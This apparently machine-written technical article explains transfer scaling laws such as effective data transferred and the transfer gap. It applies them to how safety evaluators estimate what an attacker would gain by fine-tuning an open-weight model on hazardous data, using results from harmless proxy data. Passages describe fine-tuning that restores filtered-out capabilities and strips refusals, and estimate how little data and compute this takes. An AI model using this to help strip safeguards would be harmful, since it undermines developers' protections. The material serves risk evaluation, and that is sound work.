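# Effective data transferred: estimating what real hazardous data would add to a model from tests on proxy data

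## Why evaluators train on proxy data, and what they need to infer from it

Effective data transferred expresses what a model has already learned elsewhere as an amount of data from the domain of interest. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this quantity to work out how much Python code a model's earlier training on English text was worth. AI safety evaluators have a related problem. They want to know how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further on hazardous material, but they have usually trained it only on harmless material from a nearby field. If they knew how much hazardous data a given amount of the harmless data was worth, they could estimate the danger without using any hazardous data.

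### Training, loss and learning curves

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as radiological images for a model that analyses scans.

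During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to improve its predictions. The usual score is cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss on each token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the score is the average over tokens. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth and zero for certainty.

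A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data. For loss, much of the curve tends to follow a power law, a relation in which multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted one to large models that they trained from scratch on limited amounts of web text:

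L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Here L is the loss and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. The formula gives a loss of 3.50 nats at 100 million tokens, 2.82 at a billion and 2.26 at ten billion. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by 0.80, and every doubling multiplies it by 0.94, so each further reduction of the same size takes more data. Going from 100 million tokens to a billion lowers the loss by about 0.7 nats, while going from a billion to ten billion lowers it by only about 0.55, despite adding ten times as many new tokens.

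The power law describes only the middle of the curve. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, reviewed dozens of papers and found that loss typically starts at the level of random guessing, falls as a power law, then flattens at a floor that more data cannot lower. An evaluator with four or five data points may not know which part of the curve they come from. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also tend to plot the share of correct test answers instead of the loss, and that share may not follow the same law.

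### Inability claims, and how fine-tuning undoes them

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous capability in question. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, phrase this inability claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and consider it the simplest and best understood safety argument. This argument does not rely on filters, account bans or refusal training, any of which might fail.

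It does rely on the model staying unmodified. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then downloaded over three million times a month, as its example of an irreversible release. Customers can also modify a model behind a company's interface if the company lets them fine-tune it. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore requires evaluators making an inability argument to show that the model fails at the relevant tasks even after they have fine-tuned it to succeed, and that it will keep failing if people modify it during deployment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for developers to assess an open-weight model by what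 a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can give a model an ability that its developer kept out by filtering the pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the data used to train models that predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. These models performed worse on viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, full recovery cost between 47 and 79 US dollars of chip time.

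*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered language models have resisted adversarial fine-tuning for longer, for as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs less than 100 dollars if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. If computing time costs so little, any remaining protection must come largely from the difficulty of getting the data and the skill to use them, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data are. To judge that, an evaluator needs to know how much capability a given amount of hazardous data would add to the model.

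OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains an inability claim that takes fine-tuning into account. OpenAI states that the default model did not reach the company's "High" capability thresholds, and that the larger model still did not reach them in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in those areas. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an adversary who has technical expertise, can collect data in the hazardous domain, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which pre-release tests of this kind had been published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under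 realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### Stand-ins for the data and for the test

Evaluators seldom fine-tune on real hazardous data because assembling it would itself be hazardous. *Safety Cases* similarly argues that it would be dangerous to test directly whether a system can develop a bioweapon. Ready-made data is also scarce. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports no known benchmark of realistic high-risk questions with expert answers, and warns that publishing one could pose significant security risks.

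So evaluators use stand-ins, usually for both the data and the test. They replace data from the hazardous domain (target data) with harmless data from a related domain (proxy data). They also replace a test of the hazardous capability (a target test) with a harmless test of something similar (a proxy test). Goemans and colleagues call replacing the test substitution. For example, a developer observes that a model fails a set of exercises in finding software vulnerabilities and concludes that it is bad at finding vulnerabilities. This follows only if the exercises and the test conditions are representative of the real world.

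The OpenAI biology work used both kinds of stand-in. Its training data included public biology question sets and laboratory protocols from the internet. The researchers used another model to insert errors into the protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their biology tests as benign proxies.

### Three gains

The gain from fine-tuning is the improvement in a model's performance on a stated test. If the test isn't specified, readers can easily confuse three different quantities.

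| Quantity | Fine-tune on | Test on | Do evaluators measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | proxy data | proxy test | usually |
| Transferred gain | proxy data | target test | sometimes, if a target test exists |
| Attacker's gain | target data | target test | rarely |

Only the attacker's gain answers the safety question, and the proxy gain is usually the only one on record.

The protein experiments show roughly how far the three can diverge, because the researchers had the sensitive data and could test on them. The parallel is loose, since the improvement came from enlarging the model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, not from fine-tuning. Here viral proteins are the target and non-viral proteins are the proxy. The models predict the effects of mutations and are scored by the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.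 For models trained without viral proteins, enlargement raised the score by 0.23 on non-viral proteins but only 0.07 on viral proteins. For models trained with viral proteins, it raised the viral score by 0.20. Someone who knew only the 0.23 would have overestimated the transferred improvement about threefold. They would have been nearly right about the improvement in a model trained with viral proteins, but only because the 0.23 happened to be close to 0.20.

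To find out what the data add, an evaluator also has to start from a version of the model that has already stopped refusing. Otherwise, the measured gain includes the effect of removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in their biology run partly to greater capability and partly to the model no longer refusing. On one of the tests, the released model had scored zero because it would not answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* has an estimator that illustrates the effect. It multiplies the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by the model's accuracy on a proxy test. For example, if a model complies with 5% of requests and gets 60% of the proxy questions right, the product is 0.03. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and accuracy stays the same, the product rises to 0.57, although the model has learned no new facts. Wallace and colleagues trained a version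 that does not refuse and reported its results alongside the others.

### Why the attacker's gain can be larger or smaller

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 10,000 harmless biology questions, and the model's score on a harmless biology test rises from 40% to 60%. From this proxy gain of 20 points, the evaluator needs to infer how much 10,000 hazardous examples would help an attacker.

An evaluator who measures a gain of 20 points on proxy data could be in either of two very different situations. In the first, the developer filtered the hazardous subject out of the pretraining data. The model might then start at 25% on the target test, which is the score expected from guessing if each question has four options. Hazardous data might supply the missing facts and raise the score to 70%, a gain of 45 points, whereas the harmless questions lack those facts and might raise it to no more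 than 30%. In the second, the target test asks for practical laboratory judgement that people rarely write down. Hazardous texts would not contain much of it either, so the attacker might get only from 30% to 35%, a gain of 5 points.

These numbers are invented, but real results resemble each case. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their 650-million-parameter models on the missing viral sequences, the loss on viral proteins fell by 0.36 to 0.44 nats, while the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. Anyone who looked only at the non-viral test would have concluded that fine-tuning had mildly damaged the models. In the opposite case, Wallace and colleagues built a dataset specifically to improve the debugging of laboratory protocols, the skill on which their model was furthest behind human experts, but the model still fell short of the experts after training on it.

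### The inference in outline

The evaluator infers the attacker's gain from proxy results in four steps. The first is to measure a proxy learning curve by fine-tuning on increasing amounts of proxy data and recording the score each time. The evaluator then converts the amounts of proxy data into equivalent amounts of target data. This requires a data exchange rate, which is the number of proxy examples that improve target performance as much as one target example does. Third, the evaluator extends the curve to the amount of data the attacker could plausibly obtain and afford to train on, and finally reads off the capability at that point.

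If the exchange rate is a constant 20, an attacker with 5,000 target examples has the equivalent of 100,000 proxy examples, so the evaluator needs to know the height of the curve at 100,000. If the measurements stop at 10,000, the evaluator has to extrapolate tenfold. The exchange rate is defined in terms of target performance, so by itself it leads only to the transferred gain. An evaluator with only proxy scores must also assume that scores on the proxy and target tests rise together, which they did not in the protein experiments.

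Each step therefore has premises that can fail separately. Evaluators cannot look up the exchange rate, for example. Villalobos found no simple universal law for transfer between arbitrary tasks. Results on one task predict results on another reasonably well when the two are similar, and much less well when they differ substantially. An evaluator would have to measure the rate for the particular pair of domains, which takes at least some target data or a convincing imitation of it. Hernandez and colleagues could easily get target data because their target was Python, which is harmless and plentiful. They found that training on Python was much better than training on other programming languages.

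## Effective data transferred: the 2021 definition and power law

To put a value on pretraining, Hernandez and colleagues compared models pretrained on English with models that had seen only Python.

### The measurement

The researchers used 24 billion characters of English text from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and 22 billion characters of Python from public GitHub repositories, 3% of which they set aside for testing. They trained transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) in sizes spanning four orders of magnitude. For a model of a given size, the measurement goes as follows:

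1. Train models from scratch, meaning from random initial weights, on Python datasets of increasing size. Plot their loss on the Python test set against the size of the dataset.
2. Pretrain a model of the same size on English, fine-tune it on D_F characters of Python, and record its loss on the same test set.
3. Find the dataset size at which the from-scratch curve has that same loss. This is the total effective data, D_E.
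4. Subtract the Python used in fine-tuning: D_T = D_E − D_F. The remainder is the effective data transferred.

Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on 1 million characters, and a model trained from scratch needs 51 million characters to reach the same loss. Then D_F is 1 million, D_E is 51 million, and D_T, the difference, is 50 million. The data multiplier, D_E / D_F, is 51.

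The from-scratch curve has to extend as far as D_E, which can be hundreds of times D_F, so measuring the value of pretraining for a small fine-tuning run can take far more target data than the run itself. Someone with 300,000 characters of hazardous text could not draw the curve. Drawing it could take hundreds of millions of characters, and anyone who had that much text could simply fine-tune on it and measure the attacker's gain.

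Evaluators also need to value a proxy dataset used after pretraining, whereas this measure values all of a model's pretraining in units of target data. The same method would work for this, but the reference curve would have to come from a pretrained model fine-tuned on increasing amounts of target data.

### The power law

With a fixed amount of Python, from-scratch models soon stopped improving as they got larger. Pretrained models kept improving. The value of pretraining therefore grows with model size, and Hernandez and colleagues found that one formula described it well:

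D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English text to Python, k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38, with data measured in characters. Ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by 1.5, and a model ten times as large multiplies it by 2.4. Since β is about twice α, making the model ten times as large raises D_T about as much as collecting a hundred times as much Python.

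The formula for the data multiplier follows directly. When fine-tuning data are scarce, D_T is much larger than D_F, so

(D_F + D_T) / D_F ≈ D_T / D_F = k · N^β / D_F^(1−α)

With α = 0.18, the exponent in the denominator is 0.82, so each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data divides the multiplier by 6.6. After pretraining on English, how many characters each Python character is worth therefore depends on the size of the fine-tuning dataset, and a multiplier measured at one size does not hold at another.

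The researchers reached the formula by trial. Plots of D_T alone gave noisy lines, and plots of D_T / D_F looked somewhat better. The clean pattern appeared when they plotted the share of effective data that came from pretraining, on an axis that stretches out values near 0 and 1. For each fine-tuning dataset, they fitted

D_T / (D_F + D_T) = 1 / (1 + (N*/N)^0.38)

where N* is the model size at which pretraining supplies half the effective data. The exponent was about the same for every dataset, so they kept it fixed and fitted a second power law for how N* grows with D_F. Combining the two gives the formula for D_T. It fits their runs over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in dataset size. But they found it by looking for regularities in those same runs, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new runs would be.

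Hernandez and colleagues read α as a measure of how close the two kinds of data are, with smaller values meaning closer. If the pretraining data were themselves Python, 100 million characters of them would be worth 100 million characters regardless of how much Python came later, so D_T would not depend on D_F and α would be zero. If α were 1, pretraining would be worth nothing on its own and would only increase the value of each later character of Python. Closeness depends on the direction of transfer, since English may prepare a model for Python better than Python prepares it for English.

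They attribute β to the architecture and the target data, because β stayed at 0.38 when they added code in other programming languages to the pretraining data, while α fell to 0.096. The evidence for this is weak, because they compared two pretraining mixtures but never changed the architecture or the target data. Their results suggest that β does not depend on the pretraining data, but don't show what it does depend on.

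### A worked example

To illustrate the definition, the researchers plotted a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 3 × 10⁵ characters of Python. The formula gives:

- D_F^α = (3 × 10⁵)^0.18 ≈ 9.7
- N^β = (4 × 10⁷)^0.38 ≈ 774
- D_T ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴ × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ characters

That is about 470 times the data used in fine-tuning. However, the plot labels D_T as approximately 1,000 times D_F, or 3 × 10⁸ characters.

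The gap probably arises because the 1,000 is a round number read off a plot with logarithmic axes, while the formula is fitted to dozens of runs that individually lie above or below it. The published coefficients are rounded to two significant figures, which could account for an error of about 20% at most. A different way of counting parameters is also an unlikely cause, because N would have to be six times larger to double D_T. On the axis used for the fit, the gap is the difference between a 99.8% share from pretraining and a 99.9% share.

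Doubling the data also lowers the loss only slightly, by 6% under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to web text. A 1% error in the measured loss therefore shifts the estimate of effective data by about 11%, and a 6% error doubles or halves it. The exponent for Python may differ, but any shallow curve magnifies errors in this way. So an evaluator can use D_T to tell whether an attacker's data are worth thousands of characters or hundreds of millions, but not whether the attacker needs 5,000 examples or 10,000.

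In the same example, extra target data adds little once a model has been pretrained. If the fine-tuning set grows from 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ characters, D_T rises from 1.4 × 10⁸ to 2.2 × 10⁸, and the multiplier drops from about 470 to 72. With the web-text exponent, the loss falls by about 4%, whereas ten times the data would lower a from-scratch model's loss by 20%. An attacker fine-tuning a capable model would therefore get most of the benefit from the first small batch of data and comparatively little from collecting ten times as much. This applies to loss on text like the fine-tuning data, which may not be what the attacker cares about.

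### Extrapolating to a model the size of GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, to estimate what pretraining is worth without any fine-tuning. They set D_F to one character instead of zero, because zero would make D_T zero, and a model trained only on English plainly predicts Python better than a randomly initialized one. With one character, D_F^α = 1 and D_T is k · N^β, which they put at 3.7 × 10⁸ characters of Python. (The rounded coefficients give 3.6 × 10⁸.) Going from one character to 300, about the length of a few short examples, multiplies effective data by 2.8.

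They suggested that this might explain why GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when its prompt included a few examples. They called the analysis relatively speculative. It extends the formula to models two orders of magnitude larger and datasets five orders of magnitude smaller, and it treats examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning data.

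The choice of one character also matters, because using 100 would make the estimate 2.3 times higher and nothing in the theory favours either number. An evaluator who wants to know how much hazardous knowledge a model has before any fine-tuning would be applying the formula at the point where it has no definite value.

### Where the law breaks down

The formula holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce relative to what a model of that size could use. For each model size, the researchers estimated D(N), the amount of Python at which the loss comes within 1% of the loss that unlimited Python would give. They call anything up to a tenth of that amount the low-data regime. Beyond it, their points no longer fit the formula, though the departure was smaller for models pretrained only on text. One reason they give is that the curves for large datasets nearly overlap, so a tiny change in loss corresponds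 to a huge change in effective data. They also suspect that careful tuning, which they did little of, matters more with more data. The boundary is itself approximate, because the estimates of D(N) were noisy and relied partly on judgement.

Pretraining could hurt performance when Python data was abundant. Once the Python dataset exceeded about 10⁸ characters, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on English. The small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues named this effect ossification, on the idea that pretraining hardens the weights into a configuration that later training cannot fully undo. D_T is negative in this region, which a power law with a positive coefficient cannot represent. They did not test whether better tuning would remove the effect, and they thought large models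 might behave differently. Ossification therefore gives a developer little reason to expect pretraining to hinder an attacker who fine-tunes a large model on a small hazardous dataset, since that case is at the opposite end of the range in both model and dataset size.

A further gap concerns the from-scratch runs. Kaplan and colleagues had found a single formula for the loss of English-language models of any size trained on any amount of data. The same formula fitted the Python runs poorly. Had it worked, the researchers could have inserted D_T in place of the dataset size and obtained the loss of a fine-tuned model:

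L ≈ [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C / (k · D_F^α · N^β)]^α_D

Here N_C, D_C, α_N and α_D are constants from the from-scratch law. The 2021 paper presents this equation as a possibility for future work. Without the equation, D_T can only be used to compare one model with another, and converting D_T into a loss requires the measured curve. Later laws avoid this conversion by predicting the loss directly from the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

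The study also covered only one target, one architecture and one kind of task, predicting text. It reused training settings that had worked for training on English from scratch. With the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. Hernandez and colleagues said it was unclear whether other pairs of datasets would follow a power law.

### Later measurements on language models

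De Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, repeated the measurement with human languages. They pretrained 65-million-parameter models on about 6 billion tokens of English, Russian or Chinese, and fine-tuned them on ten target languages. The models work on raw bytes, so amounts of data are comparable across scripts. After fine-tuning on 6 megabytes, D_T ranged from 26 megabytes (Russian to Chinese) to 175 megabytes (Russian to English), or 4 to 29 times the fine-tuning data. The text-to-Python formula gives about 290 million characters for a model and dataset of this size. Transfer of the same general magnitude therefore appears with other targets, but the 2021 coefficients would have overestimated it in every case, perhaps partly because of differences in pretraining and tuning.

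Related languages did transfer more. For Spanish, Portuguese was worth 164 megabytes, English 121, Russian 68 and Chinese 50. But across all the pairs, de Souza and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between D_T and several measures of linguistic distance. They take this as evidence that much of what transfers is not specific to any language.

The similarity may be due partly to how de Souza and colleagues read values off the from-scratch curve. They interpolated linearly between the dataset sizes they tried, and 12 of their 27 values fall between 47 and 52 megabytes. For Finnish, the models pretrained on Russian and Chinese had clearly different perplexities (the exponential of the loss), at 3.80 and 3.98, but their D_T differed by only 1.3 megabytes. English pretraining lowered the perplexity by a further 0.23 and raised D_T by 26 megabytes. From-scratch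 runs at more closely spaced dataset sizes might well spread these values out. De Souza and colleagues did not fit a power law to their results, so they did not test α and β.

They also saw ossification again when they fine-tuned on 6 billion tokens, where pretrained models did worse than from-scratch ones. They excluded those runs from their correlations. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found a similar crossover in much larger models. They compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on a single language with models fine-tuned from a multilingual checkpoint. The fine-tuned models were ahead at first, but the from-scratch models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. D_T is zero at the crossover by definition. They do not explain the differences between languages, and they warn that a different or longer-trained starting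 model would move the crossover.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can also make fine-tuning go worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at this than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it was better before fine-tuning. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Their explanation is that after longer pretraining, a change of the same size to the weights destroys more of what the model had learned, which is almost the reverse of hardening. Whichever mechanism is right, a formula that contains only model size and fine-tuning data cannot capture this effect, because it leaves out how long pretraining lasted.

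The fine-tuning recipe also matters a great deal. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of target data (mathematics, code or instruction-following), with 4 billion training tokens in total. They converted losses into effective target data by inverting a reference curve, much as the 2021 study did. Mixing some general web text into the fine-tuning stage multiplied the effective target data by 1.09 to 1.87, depending on the domain. Replacing the separate pretraining and fine-tuning stages with one continuous schedule had a larger effect, multiplying it by 2.8 for instruction-following, 6.4 for mathematics and 9.9 for code.

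Hernandez and colleagues had expected such details, including a smoother transition between the two datasets, to matter less than the amount of fine-tuning data. For code, changing the schedule improved results as much as using up to ten times more data. An attacker with a finished model can easily add general text but usually cannot use the continuous schedule, because developers release weights only after the learning rate has decayed and without the optimizer state. Kotha and Liang urge developers to publish earlier checkpoints with that state to help people who adapt models. Doing so could also make the same small hazardous dataset several times more useful.

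The from-scratch side of the comparison depends on the training recipe too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, at 200 million tokens, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) is 2.29 times as data-efficient as standard training, and its best recipe is 5.17 times as data-efficient. If the from-scratch baseline in the worked example became 5.17 times as data-efficient, D_T would fall from 1.4 × 10⁸ characters to less than 3 × 10⁷, even though the fine-tuned model, whose danger is in question, had not changed. A reported D_T is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the recipe on each side.

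Two papers disagree on how long a model benefits from training on synthetic data before ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.3 on a set of benchmarks after 63 billion ordinary tokens, while the model trained without synthetic data averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The paper counts this as a saving of at least 21 billion tokens, which amounts to a multiplier of 1.3 and rests on scores 0.3 points apart. Scores rise slowly late in training, so a small difference in score translates into billions of tokens. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds a benefit when ordinary text is scarce, but none by 1 billion tokens.

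### Electrocardiograms, networks and atoms

The measure is useful in other sciences because target data are often expensive. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2021 formula to transformers pretrained to diagnose heart rhythms from 2.3 million recordings and then fine-tuned on six other tasks. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six, but the exponents differ greatly from those for Python.

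The exponent on fine-tuning data was 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59 for three tasks whose diagnostic standards are similar to those of the pretraining task. It was 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, which is further from the pretraining task. Li and colleagues interpret larger values as better transfer, whereas the 2021 study interpreted smaller values as greater closeness. The exponent on model size was negative for every task, so pretraining saved more data for smaller models.

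An exponent above 1 means that the multiplier grows as fine-tuning data increase. At 1.78, ten times the data would multiply D_T by 60. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, and it may come from the shape of the from-scratch curve, because where that curve flattens, a small advantage in loss corresponds to a very large amount of data. Li and colleagues also estimated the exponents from randomly chosen points on smoothed curves, so they are less reliable than exponents fitted to many separate runs. But if the formula can fit both studies with opposite interpretations of α, α alone does not measure how close a proxy domain is to a hazardous one.

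In *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a material's energy and the forces on its atoms. The pretraining data were about 1.6 million structures computed with a fast quantum-mechanical method, and the target data were 240,000 structures computed with a slower, more accurate one. Pretrained models that were then trained on 1,000 target structures had lower errors than models trained from scratch on more than 10,000.

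Their results also show where a power law for effective data can come from. On logarithmic axes, both of their learning curves are nearly straight. If the error from scratch falls as D^(−s) and the error after pretraining falls as D_F^(−t), then setting the two equal gives

D_E ∝ D_F^(t/s)

The exponent is the slope after pretraining divided by the slope from scratch. For energy, this is 0.301 divided by 0.615, or 0.49. For forces, it is 0.134 divided by 0.394, or 0.34. By the same reasoning, the 0.18 for Python would mean that a fine-tuned model's loss falls roughly a fifth as steeply as that of a model trained from scratch. Curves with such different slopes must eventually meet, and Huang and colleagues project that they do so at about 720,000 structures for energy and 317,000 for forces, both beyond the 190,000 they had for training. The energy slopes and projected meeting point give a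 multiplier of about 29 with 1,000 structures and 2 with 190,000.

The benefit of pretraining can also disappear well before all the available target data are used. In *Bridging the Gap Between Simulated and Real Network Data Using Transfer Learning* (2025), models pretrained on simulated computer networks learned to predict delays in real ones. With 5 real scenarios, pretraining cut the average error from 19.0% to 16.2%, a reduction of about 15%. The largest reduction, 48%, came with 50 scenarios, and beyond 125 there was none. A very small fine-tuning set may not be enough for a model to use what it has already learned.

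For the atomic models, the benefit of pretraining depended on correcting the energy baseline before fine-tuning. The less and more compute-intensive methods measure energy from different baselines, and the offset can reach 70 electronvolts per atom, thousands of times larger than the model errors being compared. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model without correcting for this, its energy error was 0.026 electronvolts per atom, against 0.027 for a model trained from scratch, and its force errors were larger than the from-scratch model's. When they first shifted the baseline for each chemical element, using the same pretrained model and target data, the energy error fell to 0.017 and the force errors dropped below the from-scratch level. Without the correction, they would have concluded that pretraining gave almost no benefit. An evaluator who sees little gain from fine-tuning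 could likewise be underestimating the benefit of pretraining because of a mismatch in format or scale.

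## The transfer gap: laws that predict loss from pretraining and fine-tuning data

One of the later laws predicts a fine-tuned model's loss directly from the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data. An evaluator can then derive effective data from it by asking which combinations of the two lead to the same loss. The formula is:

L(p, f) = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

L is the loss on target data, p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to their results:

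- E is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the target data that no model could predict.
- f^−β is the fine-tuning term. All the loss above E (the excess loss) is proportional to it, so doubling the fine-tuning data multiplies the excess loss by 2^−β.
- A · p^−α is the pretraining term, which approaches zero as pretraining grows.
- G is the transfer gap. It stays in the brackets however long pretraining lasts, so even unlimited pretraining leaves an excess loss of G · f^−β, which only target data can reduce.

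### Rendered images and photographs

The formula comes from computer vision. Software can render any number of labelled training images, but rendered images differ from photographs, so rendering more may eventually stop helping. In *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) wanted to predict when that would happen. They pretrained image-recognition networks on rendered scenes of objects in a room, fine-tuned them on photographs, and measured the error rate.

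They chose a law that satisfies three conditions. With unlimited photographs, the error should fall to zero (they set E to zero for simplicity). With unlimited rendered images and a fixed number of photographs, the error should level off. With no pretraining, it should follow an ordinary power law in the number of photographs. A simple way to meet all three is to let pretraining change that power law's coefficient but not its exponent.

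They then fitted the law to one network, using between 2% and 64% of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In the notation above, the fit gave α = 0.544, β = 0.322, A = 41.8 and G = 20.0. At these values, 64,000 rendered images bring the error to within about 0.5% of its plateau, so rendering more would barely reduce it. Doubling the number of photographs would cut the error by 20%.

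Mikami and colleagues used "transfer gap" slightly differently, to mean the height of the plateau at a given fine-tuning size, G · f^−β. In their fit, this height falls from 0.76 with about 25,000 photographs to 0.25 with about 820,000. A gap reported this way therefore means little without the fine-tuning size, whereas G applies to every size.

The gap also depends on the network and the pretraining images. Gaps were smaller for larger networks and for networks pretrained on more varied scenes, with several objects and random lighting and backgrounds. Adding textures to the objects made the gap larger, perhaps because the networks learned to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. An evaluator who finds that adding more proxy data no longer helps should therefore try different proxy data before concluding that the target is out of reach.

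### The same law for text

In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) applied the formula to language. He used a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining on the Pile, a large public text collection. He took 15 checkpoints, from step 256 to step 143,000, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. He fine-tuned each one on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. Every run updated all the parameters and continued until the loss on held-out data stopped improving.

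The fine-tuning sets ranged from 10 to 1,100 tokens, so the largest was a page or two of text. The whole experiment took less than a millionth of the computing used to train Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta. Because the method doesn't need a from-scratch curve, an evaluator could fit Barnett's law with about a thousand tokens of hazardous text and a test set.

One dataset was a fictional encyclopedia, which GPT-3.5 wrote about people in a simulated world, so Pythia could not have seen its contents. Recent mathematics papers and a statistics textbook had appeared after the Pile was complete. The Pile did include the fourth dataset, emails from the energy company Enron. The fifth was the genome of a domestic cat. Barnett's fitted values were:

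| Dataset | A | α | G | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 0.730 | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.756 | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 0.627 | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| Cat genome | 43.6 | 0.718 | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |

The paper describes p sometimes as steps and sometimes as tokens, but these values make sense only if p is in steps. If p were in tokens, the pretraining term for the encyclopedia would be about 0.0001 at the first checkpoint, and pretraining would appear to have no effect.

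With p measured in steps, the bracket for the encyclopedia is 4.97 + 2.57 = 7.54 at the first checkpoint and 0.05 + 2.57 = 2.62 at the last. After fine-tuning on 1,000 tokens, the predicted loss is 3.76 nats for the first checkpoint and 1.66 for the last. Unlimited further pretraining would lower the 1.66 by only 0.02, whereas going from 500 to 1,000 tokens of encyclopedia text lowers the last checkpoint's loss by 0.10.

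For the mathematics papers, G is very small, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.17, so more pretraining could keep helping for a long time. This matters for a safety assessment that must also cover later models. If the hazardous domain resembles the mathematics papers, models pretrained for longer will need less hazardous data to reach the same loss. If it resembles the encyclopedia, longer pretraining on the same mixture will hardly change how much hazardous data an attacker needs. Barnett did not vary model size, though, and he suggests that larger models may have smaller gaps, as Mikami and colleagues found for images.

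### A small gap does not mean a close domain

Barnett interprets G as a measure of how far the target data are from the pretraining data. He expected a large gap for the cat genome because the Pile is mostly text. But the genome's G of 0.548 was slightly below that of the Enron emails, which were in the Pile.

Barnett's explanation is that the genome offers little to learn. Its irreducible loss, 2.677 nats, is by far the highest of the five. Two letters drawn at random from DNA's four-letter alphabet carry 2.77 nats, so if a token covers about two letters, even an ideal model would do barely better than guessing. G is measured in nats of excess loss, so it cannot be large when there is little excess loss. In Barnett's extreme case, random digits, a pretrained model would learn to produce them almost immediately and the gap would be close to zero, but the model would have gained no useful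 ability.

A fairer comparison takes the excess loss at the first checkpoint and asks what share of it would remain after unlimited pretraining. Because f^−β cancels, the share is the same for every fine-tuning size:

G / (A · 256^−α + G)

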